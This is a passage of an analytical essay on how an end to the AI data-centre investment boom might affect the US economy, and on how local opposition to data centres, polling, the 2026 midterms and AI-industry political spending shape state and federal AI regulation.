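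The more the AI boom has crowded out, the less its end should hurt. If data centres took electricians, savings and power from other users, those users can have them back when spending falls. If the boom instead put idle resources to work, nobody is waiting to take them over. Van Nieuwerburgh seems to lean towards the second view. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and the consumption that AI shares support together add more than a percentage point to growth, so losing them would slow growth by more than Furman's half point. But it treats the share of imports as an open question and doesn't allow for what other sectors would have done without the boom.

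Past investment booms suggest a larger drop than Furman's simulation does. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average when earlier booms ended, in countries including the United States, Australia and Japan. The biggest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. These averages include the effects of other shocks at the time, such as Japan's property crash, so they overstate the effect of investment alone. But they also include damage to lenders and confidence, which Furman's simulation mostly leaves out.

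### Who holds the losses

Amazon and Microsoft could survive a bad few years, but the firms around them are weaker. The BIS singles out engineering and construction contractors, which have comparatively poor finances and depend on a few customers. Outside investors also own a growing share of the data centres, which they lease back to the technology companies, and some of the leases have exit clauses. If a tenant leaves, the owner's lenders are left with a specialised building and no rent. One project linked to Meta raised about $27 billion of debt through a chain of special-purpose companies.

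Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying their bonds, had more than $200 billion of loans to AI firms by January 2026, about 8 percent of their lending. They charged AI firms 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues see a contradiction between lenders charging for ordinary risk and shareholders paying for extraordinary profits, so at least one group is probably wrong.

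If the funds lost a third of the $200 billion, the loss would be about 3 percent of the more than $2.2 trillion they manage. They could bear that loss, but investors might ask for their money back, and the funds might then stop lending to small and medium-sized companies, which have nothing to do with AI but employ a large share of workers. Some of the loss would also reach the banks and insurers that have lent to the funds or invested in them. An AI bust could then reduce other companies' investment, just as the boom did.

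### The telecom bust of 2001

The closest precedent is the collapse of telecom spending after 2000. Phone companies and new entrants had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, much of it with borrowed money. In July 2002 Michael Powell, the chief telecom regulator, told the Senate that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and about $2 trillion in market value in two years.

| | Dot-com and telecom bust | AI, late 2026 |
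|---|---|---|
| Spending, share of GDP | About 1.5% at the peak (telecoms) | About 2.4% (five firms, worldwide) |
| Shares, part of household net worth | 26% | 35% |
| Fall in the Nasdaq | Nearly 80% in two and a half years | About 12% by 4 December |
| Unemployment | From 3.9% in late 2000 to 6.3% in mid-2003 | 4.0% in November |
| Home construction starts | From 1.57 million in 2000 to 1.85 million in 2003 | 1.36 million in 2025 |

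The 2001 recession lasted only eight months, and GDP fell by less than half a percent, even though the S&P 500 lost nearly half its value. One reason is that the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1 percent, and homebuilding grew every year while technology investment collapsed. Employment took much longer to recover.

An AI bust would cancel fewer American factory orders than the telecom bust of 2001 did, because firms such as Lucent and Corning made much of the telecom equipment in the United States. Shareholders would lose more relative to their wealth than they did in 2001. The Federal Reserve might also be slower to cut interest rates this time, because prices rose 3.7 percent in the latest year. If AI has been adding to inflation by raising memory prices, electricity prices and wages, a bust would reduce that inflation and give the Fed some more room to cut.

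### What would come back and what would not

Housing is likely to recover first. Lower mortgage rates would bring back buyers, and electricians from data-centre sites could wire the houses. Australia's homebuilders recovered in the same way after mining investment peaked and interest rates fell. But if lenders were badly hurt or many buyers had lost their jobs, housing could stay weak even at low rates, as it did after 2008.

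Memory for phones and cars should also become cheaper, because manufacturers can move wafers back to ordinary memory and the plants they are now building would add to a glut. A collapse in AI orders is the most likely way for phones under $100 to become profitable to make again. Wholesale electricity prices would fall too, but households could still be paying for grid equipment built for data centres that were later cancelled.

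A smelter or machine-tool maker that shut because of expensive power, credit or skilled labour would probably stay shut even after those costs fell, because rebuilding it would be expensive and its suppliers and customers may have switched to other firms. Laid-off data-centre electricians would have better prospects than the coal miners of the 1980s did, because every kind of building needs electricians, but apprentices who began training in 2026 might qualify during a slump. There is little evidence so far that the AI boom has closed many plants, so the permanent loss from closures is probably still small, but it would grow with each year the boom continued.

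Some of the buildings and equipment would also survive better than others. After the telecom bust, networks sold for a small fraction of what they had cost. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network and owed about $12 billion, sold a majority stake for $250 million. The cables still worked, and cheap capacity later helped online video and cloud computing grow. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) predicts that AI infrastructure will likewise outlast the firms that paid for it, and that the eventual payoff will depend on how fast organisations adopt AI.

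That is only partly true of a data centre. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, write that telecom networks lasted long enough for new entrants to use them, but AI chips do not. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a low-end estimate from an unnamed Google architect, who thinks heavily used AI processors survive one to two years, and three at most. The same article notes that chips can lose their commercial value before they fail, because a newer Nvidia design answers queries four to five times faster than its predecessor.

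In Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus, $5.6 billion pays for computing equipment. If that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, it is worth about $1.3 billion after five years. If the building, substation and grid connection lose 3 percent a year, they are still worth about $2.2 billion of their original $2.6 billion. A bust would lower both values, but a site with a large power connection would remain useful to another data centre or a factory.

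*After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud for research. The government would be buying good buildings full of ageing chips. New chips would be far cheaper in a bust than they were in 2026, which makes the idea more affordable than it sounds, but the government would have to buy them every few years for as long as the cloud ran.

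## How the boom changes support for AI regulation

Congress and the states are deciding how strictly to regulate the companies that build AI data centres, and the boom creates pressure both for and against strict rules. People who pay more for electricity or live beside a building site may want them, while governments, investors and suppliers that earn money from the spending may resist them.

Political scientists have studied this kind of resistance in countries that depend on oil. Michael Ross's 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One of his explanations is the rentier effect, in which a government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend freely, and people who pay little tax ask fewer questions about how it governs. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo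 disputed the general claim in 2011, after following countries over much longer periods and finding that growing oil wealth did not make them less democratic. Within the United States, a 2008 study by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe found that states that depended heavily on oil and minerals had slower growth and less competitive elections.

Officials are reluctant to regulate an industry when their budgets depend on it. That part of this research could apply to AI, even though data centres will not make a state like Ohio resemble an oil monarchy. It is therefore important to know which governments receive AI money.

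### What Americans think of data centres and of AI rules

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares two national surveys from 2026. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 68 percent in both surveys, and expectations of how AI will affect the country barely changed.

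Although the results suggest that anger at data centres did not increase demand for AI regulation, the survey could easily have missed such an effect. If the 12 percent of Americans who turned against data centres were typical of the public, about two thirds of them already wanted more AI regulation, which leaves roughly 4 percent of the public who did not. If all of them changed their minds, support would rise from 68 to 72 percent. The summer survey had a margin of error of 3.5 points, and the margin on a change between two separate samples of that size is about 5 points. Even a 4-point rise would be hard to distinguish from no change, unless Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice.

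The question also doesn't measure how much people care. Someone who ranked AI rules as their twentieth concern in March and their fifth in July could give the same answer in both surveys. The answer "too little" also doesn't show what people want the government to regulate. Some respondents may have been thinking of electricity bills, and others of chatbots, job losses or AI that escapes human control.

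Polls on local data centres differ widely in their results, partly because they ask different questions:

| Poll | Date | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 27% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | 38% | 34% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 14% | 61% |

Gallup's results include almost no neutral answers, while a quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents neither supported nor opposed a data centre. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, surveyed registered voters and oversampled five states with current projects. The change between the two Annenberg surveys is more reliable than the level in any one poll, because the question stayed the same. Opinion had already shifted before those surveys. Brookings (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from September 2025 in which the public was evenly split.

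**Reasons for opposition.** In April, Gallup asked opponents of local data centers why they objected. At least half named the use of water, energy or land, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Twenty-two percent named quality of life (including traffic and property values), about 20 percent named higher bills and living costs, and 16 percent named noise and pollution. All of these are worries about the site that would apply equally to a large factory.

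People treat data centres differently from other large facilities. In a poll on ten kinds of local development that ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, helped run, support exceeded opposition by 21 points for warehouses and 2 points for power plants, but opposition exceeded support by 20 points for data centres. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomised experiment comparing data centres with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged the other three on their own pros and cons, but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data centre.

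In a separate experiment in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) told some people that a data centre's monthly water use would supply seven golf courses, and others that its electricity would power 100,000 homes. Neither comparison changed opposition much. This fits the Virginia result, since people who object to the industry would not change their minds because of how much water a data centre uses.

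The Annenberg results are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of the heaviest users. If people's views of data centres reflected their views of AI, heavy users should have been much less opposed to data centres, but 60 percent of them were opposed, compared with 64 percent of non-users. Clark and Halsey did find AI users considerably more favourable to data centres in December 2025, so the gap may have narrowed as opposition spread. Some opponents are probably judging the industry and others only their electricity bill, and a single percentage combines the two groups.

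**Distance from a site.** Living near an existing or planned data centre has little effect on people's views, according to an April finding by the Pew Research Center cited in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. The article also reports that only 8 percent of opponents in the Milltown poll knew of a data centre near their home. That is weaker evidence that opposition is symbolic, although it is often taken that way. Most Americans have no data centre nearby, so the figure would mean more beside the same figure for supporters. It also misses the many people who live near a data centre without knowing it.

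In Virginia, the state with the most data centres, the share of voters who say they would be comfortable with a new one in their community has nonetheless dropped sharply from 69 percent in 2023, according to The Spokesman-Review. Many more people will soon have one nearby. Pew found that 87 percent of existing data centres are in cities, while two thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Rural counties mostly vote Republican, so Republican officials will face more fights over data centres.

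Crowding out through interest rates may cost people more than data centres' electricity use does, but produce far less political pressure, because people blame AI for the costs they can see. New substations are visible to everyone, while homebuyers cannot tell how much of a mortgage payment is due to Amazon's bonds. If AI caused a quarter of the 2026 rise in mortgage rates, it adds about $1,200 a year to payments on a new $500,000 mortgage. Data centres add only $5 to $20 a year to a typical home's electricity bill through wholesale power prices, though households in PJM's territory pay more.

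### Blocked projects and permit pauses

Local opposition stalled or halted 48 projects worth more than $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Quartz. Hall counts at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. These totals overstate what the country lost, because a stalled project can restart or move elsewhere, and developers abandon many projects even without local opposition. Clark and Halsey cite a stricter count of 25 cancellations in 2025, up from six in 2024.

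A blocked project that moves elsewhere relieves one community but does little to ease the national shortage of electricians or lower interest rates. Clark and Halsey add that the largest operators can often avoid a fight by expanding campuses they already have. Opposition therefore mostly affects smaller companies looking for new sites, and could strengthen the few companies that dominate the industry.

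Some states have gone further. New York, under a Democratic governor, and Texas, under a Republican one, both paused permits for large data centres in 2026, according to Annenberg. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures.

A local vote against a data centre does not always stop it. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a community of about 3,000 people, rejected one for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build, according to Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, was recorded apparently telling Oracle's chief executive, "We're used to people saying no and doing it anyway," according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan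 Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for the Senate, then held a rally in front of the site. He narrowly won the Democratic primary and went on to win the seat in November.

### The November 2026 midterms

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and opponents of data centres won 40 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Towns hold such votes where opponents have organised, so the results are weak evidence about the average town. But the margins were large, with several Ohio measures passing by 70 percent or more, and an October poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

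Data centres were also an issue in elections for higher office. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's electricity regulator for the first time since 1996. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine want to pause data centre construction. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium at the start of his campaign but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

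Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centres, and Democrats spent over three times as much as Republicans, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of 34 winning governors, 32 support stronger rules for data centres and 12 support a ban or moratorium.

It is harder to say whether data centres decided any of these elections. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that the backlash helped Democrats, and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned in August that the issue was hurting Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost. But data centres were not among most voters' top issues, inflation was high, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Politicians may still conclude that data centres can sway elections, as Crowley did before the vote.

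### Rules on sites and rules on models

Nearly all of these votes and pauses concern buildings and power, but states have also passed laws on AI models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois passed a similar law in July and was the first state to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

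| | Rules on sites and electricity | Rules on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What they control | Where a data centre goes, what it pays for and what it discloses | How developers assess and report the risks of advanced models |
| Who decides | Towns, counties, utility regulators and states | State legislatures and Congress |
| Examples | Local bans, permit pauses, tariffs for large users | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law |
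| How a company can escape them | Build somewhere else | Persuade Congress to override them |

A company could obey all three model laws and still drain a town's aquifer. It could also build a quiet, solar-powered data centre and train a dangerous model in it.

Anger at data centres cannot have done much to produce the first two laws on AI models. The public was still evenly split on data centres when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and when California's governor signed SB 53 that September. The backlash could have helped only the third law, in Illinois. That law came at the height of the backlash, four months before seven communities in the state voted against data centres. Party control looks like a better explanation. All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures. Ohio and Texas have had some of the fiercest fights over data centres, but their Republican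 governments passed no comparable law.

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development. The immediate reason seems to have been warnings about the dangers of AI itself, which dominated political debate that month. But the bill that moved forward was about electricity. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies were responsible for making AI safe, and in the same week scheduled a vote on who pays for data centres' grid connections (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). By the end of the month, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

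This is the clearest sign that anger over bills can draw attention away from AI models, though Congress probably would not have passed a law regulating the models in 2026 anyway. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on such a law and that President Trump opposed regulation.

### Who depends on the boom

**Local and state budgets.** Counties are the closest parallel to Ross's oil states. Suppose a county raises $100 million a year in property tax, $30 million of it from data centres. If they left, the county would have to raise everyone else's property tax by 43 percent to maintain services, so its officials would be reluctant to offend the operators. Clark and Halsey found that counties which welcome data centres defend the decision on fiscal grounds, and that Goochland County in Virginia created a special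 zone that avoids disputes over approval. After the midterms, the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned that communities with moratoria could miss out on tax revenue.

State governments are in almost the opposite position. Texas taxes oil at 4.6 percent of its value but exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion, according to figures in Ruddock. Virginia gave up more than $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, when the industry added 1,610 jobs there, Quartz reports. That is about $1 million per new job. The figure overstates the cost of each job, because the exemption also covers older data centres, but it explains why tax breaks have become a campaign issue. The rentier effect works when a government spends an industry's money on its citizens. Many voters believe their state is spending citizens' money on the industry instead, and James Talarico,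 who wants to end the Texas exemption, won a Senate seat there.

The federal government depends on the boom for economic growth and a strong stock market. In July, Trump called data centres "cash cows" that bring states jobs and lower taxes, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Johnson opposed a moratorium by warning about China. Neither based his argument on share prices, but any president has reason to worry about them. If a new rule made investors expect lower AI profits and shares fell by 10 percent, households would lose about $6 trillion and might cut their spending by about half a percent of GDP.

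The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this restraint in his 1982 essay *The Market as Prison*. He argued that when a reform threatens profits, businesses invest less and people lose jobs, which punishes the government even without any lobbying. Many more Americans own AI shares than work in AI, so this pressure affects more people than it would for an ordinary industry of the same size. But it is weaker in towns with no data centre and few shareholders.

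Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate races, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets significant funding from Anthropic. The industry is therefore divided, and part of its money supports rules on models.

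The two sides fought hardest in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters support such laws. Leading the Future may still have shown other legislators that writing one can draw heavy spending against them.

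In November, Leading the Future also lost the competitive race it spent the most on. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) finds that the crypto and AI industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Leading the Future spent the rest of its general-election money mostly on safe seats. That spending buys goodwill from candidates who would have won anyway, which may help the industry when Congress writes a law.

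**Overriding state laws.** Companies that dislike state rules on AI models can ask Congress to replace them. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The midterms made such a bill harder to pass on the industry's terms, but Trump can veto anything stronger until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to produce a light federal law. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard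 and tougher oversight, though not an end to differing state laws. A compromise would probably combine some federal requirements with some limits on the states. Legislators who came to office opposing data centres would have to decide how much those limits matter to them.

### The case that crowding out builds support

The main obstacle to AI regulation was weak political pressure, not public opinion. Two thirds of Americans already wanted more regulation, including 58 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats in the Annenberg survey. But few of them voted on the issue, and no organisation connected them with legislation in Washington. Higher bills and data centre construction have since led people to organise. Spotlight PA (2026) counts more than 800 groups in 49 states opposing some 1,500 planned data centres. Their members know their legislators, have learned to fill public meetings,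 and have just watched candidates backed by the industry lose.

Local governments can also refuse the permits that AI companies need to build data centers, whereas a state legislature has little leverage over the companies' research. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) quotes El-Sayed telling a rally that officials "cannot approve any more of these until we have federal-level guardrails". A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would pause construction nationwide. If enough states refused permits until Congress regulated AI, companies might come to prefer a federal law to the delay.

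Nuclear power is an encouraging precedent for AI regulation. Local campaigns against reactors in the 1970s grew into a national movement, and federal safety rules became much stricter that decade. More Americans oppose a data centre in their area (71 percent) than a nuclear plant (53 percent).

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about whether to join this movement. Hauser (2026) argues in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that if they believed their own warnings, they would compromise on some of their other policy preferences. For many of them, that presumably means opposing data centres they would otherwise welcome. Andy Masley, who has spent years correcting exaggerated claims about data centres' environmental harm, is more doubtful. He thinks the backlash is a good chance to get more people to think seriously about AI, but is unlikely to make AI safer by itself.

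### The case that it diverts or blocks regulation

Nuclear power is an imperfect precedent for AI. A reactor's most serious danger is an accident at the site, so its neighbours and its safety regulators worry about the same thing. A data centre's neighbours worry about water, noise and bills, but the most serious risks of an AI model don't depend on where its servers are. A company can therefore address all of the neighbours' concerns without changing how it tests its models.

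Voters seem ready to accept that bargain. *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reports a July poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Given a choice, 57 percent of registered voters preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and bills, and 23 percent preferred a moratorium. Fifty-eight percent would let a data centre go ahead if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for its grid connection and went through public review. The Milltown poll, which offered no alternative, found 49 percent in favour of a moratorium, so perhaps half of that support would disappear once companies agreed to cover their costs.

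Companies have noticed, and two days after the election OpenAI published a list of commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers to write clear rules for the industry's construction. Paying for substations adds little to the price of a data center campus, and it could break up the coalition that might otherwise have demanded rules on AI models. Nicol Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that pausing construction does not hold AI companies accountable either.

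Fossil fuels offer a precedent for this outcome. Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* (2026) compares the data-centre fights with those over pipelines and fracking. Local campaigns against fossil fuels won many of their fights but hardly affected the industry's total output. New York banned fracking in 2014, but companies drilled in Texas and New Mexico instead, and national oil output rose by about half over the next decade. Congress never put a general limit on carbon emissions.

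Partisanship could also weaken support for AI regulation. Democrats spent far more than Republicans on data-centre advertisements and won the election. If Republican politicians conclude that opposing AI companies is a Democratic cause, fewer of them will vote for regulation, even though 58 percent of Republican voters want more of it. Without enough Republican votes, Congress cannot overturn a veto.

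The evidence so far suggests that, in the short run, the backlash diverts attention from regulating AI models to restricting data centres. It has led to dozens of local bans and two state permit pauses, but not clearly to any law on AI models. The long-run effect is less certain, because the officials the backlash helped elect take office in January 2027, and the governors among them will decide on both kinds of rules.

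### What a downturn would change

If AI spending fell, the industry would lose some of its political strength. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and its donors' fortunes depend on AI companies. Counties would stop expecting new tax revenue. Officials would have less to lose by regulating, as Ross's argument implies for an oil state whose oil money runs out. But Lindblom's argument implies that a government is least willing to risk job losses and falling share prices when it already faces them. A governor with a shrinking budget might also offer new tax breaks to restart construction.

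Opponents would lose some strength too, because developers would propose fewer sites and fewer people would have a reason to attend a meeting. Anger over bills would last longer, since customers could still be paying for unused substations.

Earlier busts quickly led to regulation of what had failed. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounting in July 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act on banks in July 2010, after the financial crisis. An AI bust would expose unpaid loans, broken leases and stranded grid equipment, so Congress would probably regulate private credit and data-centre finance. Rules on AI models would more likely follow an accident caused by a model, which could happen in a boom or a bust.

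The backlash could also fade without a crash. Schneier on Security suggests that the surge in data-centre building may be temporary, because developers are finding ways to make advanced models smaller and cheaper to run, and users already adapt freely published models for less powerful computers. Towns would then have fewer construction permits to refuse, and refusing one would give them no control over models that people run on their own computers.
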